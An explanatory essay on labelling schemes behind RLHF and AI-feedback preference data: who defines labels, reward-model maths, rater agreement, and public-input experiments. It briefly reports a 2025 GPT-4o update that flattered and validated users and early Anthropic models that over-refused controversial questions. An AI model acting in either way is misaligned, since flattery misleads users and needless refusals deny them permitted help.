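# Power and bias in the labelling schemes behind AI feedback and preference data

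## How feedback labels are made and who controls each step

A developer first trains a large language model on a huge body of writing until it can estimate which words are likely to come next. At that stage, the model will continue abusive text as readily as useful text. To make it useful, the developer collects judgements of its answers and adjusts the model towards the answers that did well. If people supply the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* as the dominant technique for this purpose. Judgements from another model are usually called AI feedback.

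Feedback judgements rest on a labelling scheme: the categories that raters may use ("helpful", "harmful", "better"), their definitions, and the rules for applying them. Raters are paid to label or compare answers, and they work from written instructions called guidelines. The label owner is whoever can define a label, rule on hard cases and change the definition. In commercial practice, this is usually the company that builds the model. Research on biased labels has mostly examined raters' backgrounds and blind spots, while a smaller body of work examines the people who chose the categories.

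### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The model writes two answers. In answer A, it writes two sentences, warning that the combination can raise blood pressure and advising her to ask a pharmacist first. In answer B, it writes three paragraphs, explaining both drugs fluently and concluding that an occasional dose is fine for most people. A rater then makes a preference comparison, which means judging which answer is better.

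A rater may well pick one answer when asked which is more helpful, but might pick the other when asked which is less harmful. Coyne points out that the wording also signals whose view the rater should give. "Which best fits company policy?" encourages raters to guess the developer's opinion, while a question about what most people would find offensive encourages them to guess the public's.

Developers seldom publish how they collect feedback labels, and one of the most detailed accounts dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge answers from versions of GPT-3, its language model at the time, and used their judgments to produce InstructGPT. Each contractor scored an answer from 1 to 7, filled in yes-or-no boxes such as "gives harmful advice", and then ranked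 between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36.

Other developers show raters two answers at a time and ask them to mark their preference on a scale. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models, which has no tie and forces the rater to lean one way. He says almost everyone then reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected". The label is then the same whether a rater slightly preferred A or thought B was dangerous.

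The next step is aggregation, which combines several raters' labels into one training signal, such as the majority verdict or the percentage who chose A. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each of most InstructGPT comparisons, so there was usually nothing to aggregate. The reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, then combined different people's views.

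In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty when the model moves far from its starting version, since training too hard on the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train directly on the labelled comparisons.

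A commercial model usually trains on several reward signals at once. The developer chooses the signals and their weights, so it can change the model's behaviour without redefining "helpful". In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

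An AI judge, a model that applies the labelling scheme in place of a human rater, can take over one step in this sequence, the choice between A and B. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a post on the company's early method, describes two phases. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and then AI feedback based on those principles, instead of human feedback, picks the more harmless answer for reinforcement learning. The practice has since widened. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the current document to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present that document, *Claude's Constitution*, as a description of Anthropic's intentions for the model. AI judges have some discretion because written principles leave gaps, but the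 developer now supplies both the scheme and the judge, whereas a human rater brings opinions formed elsewhere.

### Turning preferences into scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give answer A a score r_A and answer B a score r_B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A pulls ahead, the closer the probability comes to 1.

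The formula also runs backwards. Write p for the share of raters who prefer A, and d for the gap r_A − r_B. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), then 1 − p = e^(−d)/(1 + e^(−d)). Dividing the first by the second leaves p/(1 − p) = e^d, and taking logarithms gives

r_A − r_B = ln(p/(1 − p))

If eight raters in ten prefer the short ibuprofen answer, the score gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Nine in ten gives 2.20, and 99 in a hundred gives 4.60. A unanimous vote would require an infinite gap, which is one reason a reward model cannot match the votes on each pair exactly. Training instead adjusts the scores across tens of thousands of pairs at once, so that the answers raters chose score higher as often and as clearly as possible.

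Only the gap between two answers' scores has meaning, because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, which they set at the average score of answers their contractors had written. The gap also doesn't show why raters voted as they did. An 80% share may mean that every rater was unsure, or that eight in ten were certain and the other two were appalled. Lambert objects more broadly that one number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the rater's culture and the screen's design, and that training then optimizes strongly for that number.

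Reward models predict labellers' preferences moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

### Agreement, error and bias

Those figures sit close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, 72.6%. Inter-rater agreement, how often raters give the same label, is the commonest check on label quality, but the raw percentage flatters, because two people who answered at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes out the part that chance would produce:

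kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters mark 100 answers as "harmful" or "not harmful" and agree on 80. If each uses either label half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the answers, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The correction is larger when one label is rare. If both raters call 90 of the 100 answers "not harmful", chance agreement rises to 0.82, and the same 80 matches give a kappa of about −0.11, which is worse than chance. For the InstructGPT contractors, a chance rate of one half would put kappa near 0.45, though the interface allowed ties, so the true chance rate may differ.

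Kappa does not measure whether labels are correct, and labels can be wrong because of random error or bias. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer the short ibuprofen answer (answer A), and accidents such as misclicks flip one label in ten. The share of labels favouring A falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. Answer A still wins, and enough data will recover the order as long as accidents flip fewer than half of the labels and affect both answers equally. Bias shifts labels towards one answer. If raters mistake length or fluency for quality, answer B may win, and more labels with the same bias will only reinforce the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both habits as common sources of error in preference data. It separates them from preference ambiguity, in which one user wants detail and another finds it tiresome,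 and neither label is a mistake.

Inconsistency in real ratings seems to contain a good deal of bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters who contradicted themselves most from two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The shift in the mean is stronger evidence of bias, because noise alone can flip close votes, but errors that fall evenly on both sides would leave the average roughly unchanged.

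Bias in a labelling scheme affects every rater who uses it, whereas a colleague with a different background may offset one rater's bias. InstructGPT tended to give several possible answers to simple questions that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because their instructions told raters to reward epistemic humility, that is, candour about uncertainty. They did not test this by retraining with different instructions. If they are right, the raters who followed the instructions most carefully did the most to produce the fault, and high agreement between raters, as measured by kappa, would have hidden it.

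### The chain, and what the label owner can do

The developer is at the top of the chain. Below it is usually an intermediary, such as a staffing firm, outsourcer or platform, that finds the raters. OpenAI found raters through Upwork and Scale AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, refers to partner "data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection and safety evaluation under procurement contracts that also set wellness standards. Users come after the raters, followed by people who are affected by an answer but never typed a prompt, such as a patient whose carer asked the chatbot.

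Information is lost between steps. The InstructGPT raters could not see the setting in which a customer's prompt arose. Many of the customers were building products for other people, whose interests might differ from the customers' own. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they do not claim that it was the right one.

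Within this chain the label owner has six powers.

- To define. OpenAI's researchers at first had raters mark outputs as "potentially harmful". They dropped the category because it took too much speculation about how someone would use the text, and put narrower ones in its place, such as sexual content or denigration of a protected class.
- To select. The same researchers screened raters partly by how closely their labels matched the researchers' own.
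- To pay, and therefore to refuse work. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which much of the first batches goes in the bin while the buyer works out what it wants.
- To overrule. Coyne argues that this power is unproblematic only where raters exist to extend the designers' own judgement to new cases. If they supply independent evidence, or speak for the public, a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to think again.
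- To keep the scheme secret. Outsiders normally never see the guidelines, according to Lambert. OpenAI published InstructGPT's and later deleted them, and he hosts a recovered copy. Without guidelines and data, nobody outside can check whether the finished model reflects the instructions that raters received.
- To change it. OpenAI's instructions evolved during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the final models.

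Raters also have some power, because they choose the label for each item. Most comparisons go to only one contractor, so nobody else repeats that choice. Finding out how much this discretion matters relative to the six powers would take fieldwork.

### Whose reading prevailed at two annotation companies

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied companies that label images for computer vision. They began fieldwork in June 2019 at a firm in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. In July they went on to a smaller firm in Sofia that relied on about 60 freelancers, refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Over several weeks they watched the work, sometimes joined in, and collected clients' instructions. Their 24 interviews included managers at larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India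 and staff at a Berlin company that commissions labelled images. They used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from observations instead of testing a preset hypothesis.

The client's interpretation prevailed. In Buenos Aires, a doubtful case went from the annotator to a reviewer, then the team leader, then quality assurance, and finally the client. The founder in Sofia said of clients, "we usually obey everything that they say". Informants at both companies and the outside managers defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. Workers at both sites took questions to their superiors far more often than they settled them among themselves.

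In one project, the client had to do little. A prospective customer asked the Buenos Aires team to count and classify vehicles at a petrol station but did not specify the categories. The team settled on five, added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they went, and wondered whether ambulances needed their own class. The quality analyst explained that they were trying throughout to guess what the client would value.

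For the Sofia company's face-labelling project, the client emailed annotators instructions to assign each face a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no entry for people from the Middle East, although about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from there. The annotator who managed the project recalled no questions about the list, and his colleagues called the labels straightforward. Two of them might have agreed on nearly every face despite the missing category.

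Miceli and colleagues explain that silence through the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose categories that people come to see as natural. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about who decided. They interviewed the Sofia annotators in English, which many spoke with difficulty, and freelancers on piece rates may have given short answers out of caution or haste as much as conviction. The researchers also report that workers found clear instructions a relief, especially under tight deadlines, and felt overwhelmed without them.

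The team chose companies with clear hierarchies because it expected decisions to be easier to trace there, and these firms were also the most willing to let researchers in. The results are therefore weak evidence about crowdwork platforms, where the chain of command is harder to see. The team did not count how many labels a client's ruling changed. The study covered image labelling, several years before ChatGPT. Choosing between two answers about ibuprofen leaves more to the rater than marking a scratch on a car door, which has an edge that a client can point to. OpenAI's shared chat room, where researchers answered contractors' questions about edge cases, resembles the route that questions took in Buenos Aires. But raters can only ask about cases they recognise as doubtful, and when only one person labels a comparison, there is no second label to expose the ones they miss.

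## Deciding whose judgement the labels should record

Before writing any definitions, a label owner has to decide whose judgement the labels will record. "Harmful" can mean harmful in the company's opinion, harmful in fact, or harmful in the public's opinion, and one rater might label the same text differently under each meaning. Coyne describes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, give evidence about something the designers don't know, or hold authority as representatives of a wider population. The owner's choice affects whom it hires, what it asks them, how it checks their work and how it combines their votes.

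### What each role requires

The simplest role for raters is extension. The designers can't read a hundred thousand answers, so they pay raters to label them as the designers would. If a rater and a designer disagree, the rater is wrong by definition. The owner should therefore hire people whose labels match the designers', remove those who diverge too often, and word its questions so that raters think about company policy. It can test raters with reference answers, which it labels in advance. Any remaining disagreement is noise, so a majority verdict is usually enough.

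Raters' labels are evidence when the designers can learn something from them. Sometimes the designers want to learn a fact, such as whether ibuprofen interferes with a particular blood-pressure tablet. They then need raters with relevant knowledge and should ask them what they know. Agreement between raters who judge separately is encouraging here, because they are probably converging on the same fact.

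The Condorcet jury theorem supports using majority verdicts on questions of fact. Suppose each rater judges independently and is right 70% of the time. The majority of three raters is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the majority of eleven is right about 92% of the time. Adding raters makes the label worse, however, if they are usually mistaken. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time.

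Evidence can also concern what a community believes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Raters then work like respondents to an opinion poll. The owner needs a sample of raters that resembles the population and should record the percentage on each side, because the poll is meant to measure that split. Coyne advises against reference answers and agreement scores here, since both would penalise raters for holding the views the poll is trying to discover.

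Raters can also have authority, meaning that their decision counts because of who they are, as a jury's verdict does. Coyne argues that a lone contractor lacks this authority, but that a group may gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to follow their decisions. Developers should ask these raters what the system ought to be able to produce. Reference answers and agreement scores are out of place, since representatives may legitimately disagree. Votes should be counted fairly, and majority rule is the usual default, though a minority that is always outvoted may deserve extra weight.

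The developer's agreement is the harder condition to meet. Coyne compares that agreement to a government creating an independent agency, but a government often needs to change the law to abolish an agency, whereas a developer can ignore its panel the next time it trains a model.

The roles of evidence and authority can support each other. A jury, for example, has authority partly because its members are likely to find the truth. Extension and authority conflict, because dismissing raters who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that gave them their standing. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the designers want their labels to follow the facts or the public's views. In that case, they should hire raters who know about those things.

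### How schemes go wrong

Developers rarely state which role they have in mind, and Coyne identifies three faults that can result. He calls the first self-defeat, where parts of a scheme work against each other. For example, a scheme's owner might want the community's view of what is offensive but dismiss raters who disagree with its staff. The labels would then neither represent the community fairly nor reliably reflect the owner's policy.

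Vague instructions can lead raters to answer different questions. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious rater could have judged harm by OpenAI's standards, their own, or their neighbours', and the reward model would then learn from a mixture of these judgements. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often agree so little. He doesn't test the idea, although it would be easy to give the same comparisons to groups of raters with different instructions.

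Misattribution is a mismatch between how a developer describes its scheme and how the scheme works. A company might announce that representatives of the public chose its rules, even though it kept the power to screen the representatives, reword their answers and discard the result. If the model later caused harm, the company would appear to share the blame with people who had little control. Coyne regards this as especially serious and calls it a kind of "responsibility laundering".

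### What three early schemes were for

In 2022 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind each published an account of training a language model with human feedback. Methods have changed since, but these accounts are unusually direct about what the raters were for.

OpenAI's researchers chose extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "We are aligning to our preferences," and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off for applicants. But they also wanted raters sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and they asked applicants to assess their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about such groups. Coyne counts this as a minor case of self-defeat, because asking for a self-assessment treats the rater as a source of knowledge. But his own exception seems to cover it, because designers who want their labels to reflect other groups' sensitivities have good reason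 to hire people who know about those sensitivities.

Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and they mostly let raters interpret the words. In ordinary conversations, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke harmful answers from the model and chose the more harmful one. The team selected raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations instead of filtering them by agreement, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. It hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking.

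Coyne reads this as the evidence role, but the crowd was small. When the team chose its regular raters, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is one half. That would be a failure for a scheme based on extension, but it is ambiguous for one based on evidence, because either side may have been right. The raters were probably unreliable on facts. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

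Coyne also argues that the Anthropic team undermined its own aim by keeping a Slack channel in which, he says, its researchers discussed hard cases with raters and so diluted the raters' judgement. In their account of data collection, Bai and colleagues say the channel was for checking that pay was fair and hearing about problems, so the example is weaker than he suggests.

DeepMind's scheme for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions, fell between the other two. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, broke good dialogue down into written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters about each one separately. Coyne classes the scheme as evidence, since whether an answer breaks a rule looks like a factual matter. But the designers wrote the rules, and a ban on financial advice is a policy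 choice that no outside standard requires. So the raters gave evidence about whether answers broke rules that were themselves an extension of DeepMind's judgement. In a post about Sparrow, DeepMind (2022) called the rules preliminary and expected better ones to require input from policy makers and social scientists, among others.

### Applying one view or surveying many

Shortly before these papers, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) made a similar distinction for text labelling in general in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines state one belief and raters apply it whatever they think themselves. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions and the dataset works as a survey. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher who studies disagreement about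 hate speech needs descriptive ones. The prescriptive approach corresponds closely to extension, and the descriptive approach to evidence about a community's views. Röttger and colleagues warn that a scheme that doesn't specify which approach it uses produces labels that neither apply one view consistently nor show the range of views.

They illustrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or non-hateful. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

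| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa here is Fleiss's, which handles more than two raters. Chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the descriptive group, which is why its kappa is so low. Raters in the control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but agreed no more than the descriptive group, who gave personal opinions, so the detailed guidelines must have made most of the difference. The experiment covers one task with two possible labels, and it measures consistency, not whether the definition was good.

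Both approaches have drawbacks. Prescriptive guidelines can grow long and still never cover every case. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's ran to 300 pages. If the owner publishes its guidelines, though, outsiders have one stated belief to criticise. Descriptive labelling needs dozens or hundreds of raters for each item, and Röttger and colleagues cite one study that collected labels from 641 people for only 15 examples. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's data had a single label, so the data could not have served as a survey of opinion on any one of them, whatever instructions the labellers received.

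### Should the developer decide?

Developers have three good arguments for keeping the decision. First, they own the product, and Coyne adds that they have an interest in their reputation and perhaps in their own speech. Second, they can offer consistency, as the hate-speech experiment suggests, and users benefit when a chatbot treats similar requests alike. Third, if the labels openly record the developer's judgement, the developer answers for the results, whereas a developer that defers to raters has an excuse for leaving a bad label alone. The third argument is probably the strongest, because accountability protects people the model might harm, while ownership mainly protects the owner.

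One argument for wider input is about legitimacy. A few employees are choosing how a system will speak to millions of people who had no part in the choice, and Coyne sees a risk of elitism and paternalism in this. The objection holds even if the rules are good. The other argument is about knowledge, and it applies even to a developer that doesn't care about democracy. People who suffer a kind of harm are often the first to recognise it. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic. If a developer's staff shared that bias, they could write it into the guidelines.

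The two arguments for wider input support choosing different groups of people. A group chosen for legitimacy needs to be proportional to the population, but a proportional sample of 100 people may contain one member of a small minority, or none. An owner that wants to find overlooked harms needs a deliberately varied group, even if its makeup differs greatly from the population's.

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes broader and deeper public participation in AI governance, from development to deployment. One of his five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds. He is also wary of another layer of bureaucracy and would rather leave democratic control to existing political institutions. For labelling, his position is persuasive on small matters, such as whether a chatbot uses exclamation marks, which few people would want to put to a public vote. It is weaker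 for decisions that affect people who never chose the product, especially where no existing institution has considered them.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to scepticism of this kind in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They describe eight common sceptical arguments as "traps" that seem plausible but rest on misconceptions, while accepting that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. Sætra and colleagues (2022) object to loose use of the word "democratic" in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, because democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. Their objection also applies to labelling, since a developer could poll thousands of people on which answer they prefer without giving any of them a say in what they are asked.

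### An experiment with public principles

One experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), did give the public a say over the rules. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,002 American adults to help write the principles that an AI judge would apply. The participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not track race, and the team screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

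Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's existing constitution. Everyone had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (about 38 per person). The team removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

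To choose among the statements, the team sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and multiplied together the share of each group that agreed with a statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The team accepted statements from the highest score down until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. The team then merged overlapping statements and rewrote the list as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

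A statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group to pass, because no share can exceed 1. This is stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. However, the method protects only the groups it detects. If a minority made up 10% of both groups and unanimously opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the score would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement would pass.

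The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The public model and the Anthropic model scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information.

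The results on harmlessness are less clear. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent, but they also report that the standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into scores. They describe this gap, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, as only just statistically significant. Even its direction is somewhat uncertain, because the row is labelled "harmfulness" in their results table but the text refers to "harmlessness". The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the whole spectrum, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion.

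The experiment shows that public input can change a model without an obvious loss of ability, but not that the model follows the resulting principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) still listed the question as uninvestigated a year later. Participants never saw examples of model behaviour, could not discuss the statements with one another, and did not decide what should happen when principles conflict.

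The researchers also kept much of the label owner's power, because they chose the opening statements, the cut-off and the final wording. They tried to change as little as possible and avoid claiming to speak for the American public. A company that advertised this procedure as public control would come close to misattribution.

### Matching the role to the question

Coyne recommends that developers split a broad value such as helpfulness into separate questions and choose a role for each. A comparison of two answers about ibuprofen would become one question about accuracy and another about tone, each with its own raters and checks. He assigns roles to four kinds of question as follows.

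| Kind of question | Example | Role | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | No right answer exists, and the designers own the product |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | Community standards settle the matter |
| Factual accuracy | Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | The designers know no more than the raters |
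| Political controversy | Should the model state who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority | Refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy |

His reason for leaving style to designers holds for matters of taste, but style can also harm people. OpenAI's ownership of GPT-4o, for example, did not excuse the flattery that the model's 2025 update produced. The participants in the constitution experiment also asked for clear language and for flexibility towards people with disabilities, which are partly matters of style. A developer should keep control of tone only where users don't depend on it.

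For offensiveness, the difficulty is choosing which community to poll. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on the harm of sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all eight condemned support for mass murder. The owner of a global chatbot would get different answers depending on where it ran its poll. A poll also doesn't determine what the model should do. If 30% of people find a lyric offensive, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to stop the model from quoting it, and that decision requires either extension or authority.

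Treating judgements about medication doses as evidence is clearly right, but the reason given is incomplete. Designers may know no more about drugs than raters do, so they should consult pharmacists and doctors, as Coyne's own rule on expertise implies. Asking more untrained raters could make the labels less accurate, as the Condorcet arithmetic shows.

The election example combines a question of fact with a question of policy. Joe Biden won in 2020, and no panel should vote on that. Representatives of the public could reasonably decide whether a chatbot should answer political questions at all. In the constitution experiment, the public model explained why the evidence shows that the moon landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model also declined more often to give political opinions. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose prompts to bring out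 differences between the models, but it suggests that ordinary people's principles can lead a model to treat questions of fact differently from questions of opinion.

Splitting the questions leaves the developer with several scores for each answer and no rule for combining them. Coyne acknowledges this problem and suggests choosing a role for that decision too. Developers already choose the weights on their reward signals, and a small enough weight would give a representative panel's judgements almost no influence on the finished model.

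## Writing the categories and instructions for people and for AI judges

Once a label owner knows whose judgement it wants, it has to turn words like "harmful" into questions that a rater can answer. This takes six steps, from deciding the purpose of the labels to testing the draft. The owner's choice at each step can bias the labels before rating begins.

Judges might have to answer the question "Which answer is less harmful?" about advice on a medication dose. A man with a headache asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets he can take in a day. Answer A gives no figure and tells him to ask a pharmacist. Answer B gives the usual adult limit of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses, but doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.

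### Drafting the scheme

The owner should first write down what the labels are for. Labels that train a reward model only need to record which of two answers is better. Labels that train a filter need to record whether an answer is bad enough to block, and neither paracetamol answer is that bad. An owner that reused comparison labels for its filter would treat the loser of every pair as harmful. The purpose also determines whose harm counts. If the owner mainly wants to avoid blame for bad advice, answer A looks safer. If it wants people to take medicines safely, there is a good argument for answer B.

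Raters for Anthropic's early models judged only how harmful the answers were, and a refusal is hard to beat on that test. The resulting model often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could go on refusing for the rest of the conversation. For later tests, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, told raters to prefer the more open and thoughtful answer when two were similarly harmless. On harmlessness, a model trained only to be helpful then scored much closer to one trained to be both helpful and harmless than it had in Anthropic's earlier work. The team attributes this to the new instruction. But it had also switched from workers on the online labour marketplaces Upwork and MTurk to workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI, so the instruction may not explain the whole change.

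The next step is to split words that cover several qualities. In the paracetamol case, "harmful" could mean that the dose is wrong, that the answer leaves out a danger, or that a man in pain gets no help. Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends rule-level labels, where the rater judges the answer against each rule separately. The owner might write four questions.

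| Question | Answer A (ask a pharmacist) | Answer B (states the limit) | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give a wrong dose? | No | No | Tie |
| Does it tell him how much he can take? | No | Yes | B |
| Does it send him to someone who can check his other medicines? | Yes | No | A |
| Could it help someone take an overdose? | No | Slightly | A |

A rater who saw only the original question might well choose A, because an answer without a figure can't contain a wrong one. With separate questions, the rater also has to consider what the man loses by not getting a figure. However, splitting the question introduces its own bias, because each extra question gives its subject more weight. Two of these questions concern what could go wrong if someone acts on the answer, and only one concerns the man's loss, so A wins two to one on a simple count. The owner could make the count even by adding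 a question about whether a man who gets no figure is likely to guess.

Owners also find it hard to notice questions or categories they have left out. Miceli and Posada (2021), in *Wisdom for the Crowd*, collected 210 instruction documents for labelling images from three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, and interviewed 27 annotators and computer-vision practitioners. Most instructions for sorting people by race followed conventions from the United States. Instructions for self-driving cars listed road signs and animals that made little sense where the workers lived. The lists of categories also reflected commercial aims, favouring those that the client could sell or that were easy to compute.

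These findings are preliminary. One platform's self-driving work supplied 152 of the 210 documents, and a car built for North American roads needs to recognise North American signs. Miceli and Posada also didn't test whether other categories would have led to a different system, so their evidence is stronger on where the categories came from than on how much damage they did.

The owner must then decide which options raters can choose from. Neither paracetamol answer contains a wrong dose, so a rater who can't choose "tie" has to choose on some other basis, such as length. "Cannot judge" is a separate option for raters who don't know the limit for paracetamol. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding any opinion, or made one up on the spot from cues in the question. A form with no "cannot judge" box records those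 answers the same way as firm preferences.

The "cannot judge" box can also create a bias, depending on how the owner treats those replies. Suppose ten raters compare the two answers. Six tick "cannot judge", three choose B and one chooses A. If the owner deletes the six, B has 75% of the vote and a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10, based on only four raters. If the six had been forced to guess and had split evenly, B would have had 60% and a gap of 0.41. Deleting the six gives more influence to the confident raters, who may or may not know more about medicines. If the owner keeps a count of "cannot judge" replies, it can at least see that it needs to ask a pharmacist.

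Raters may not hold their preferences firmly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which raters did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. The paper suggests asking raters how confident they are, or having them state their criteria before they choose.

When the separate questions have different winners, the label depends on how the criteria are ranked. If the owner uses a strict ranking, raters move to the next question only after a tie. Here the question about wrong doses comes first and ties, so B wins if the question about how much the man can take comes second, and A wins if either of the other two does. The same four judgements could therefore train the model in opposite directions depending on the order, and the questions after the deciding one would have no effect. Under a system of weights, B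 wins only if the weight on telling him the limit exceeds the combined weight on the pharmacist and the overdose.

A ranking that suits the typical user may not suit someone else. If the man adds that he has just taken a cold remedy, the limit in answer B could lead him to take too much. The two answers then no longer tie on the question about wrong doses, and answer A wins under either ranking.

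The cold remedy would make a good boundary case, an example in the guidelines that shows where a category ends. Clear examples like this probably account for part of the agreement that detailed guidelines produced in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But the owner chooses the examples, and workers may copy more from them than the owner intends.

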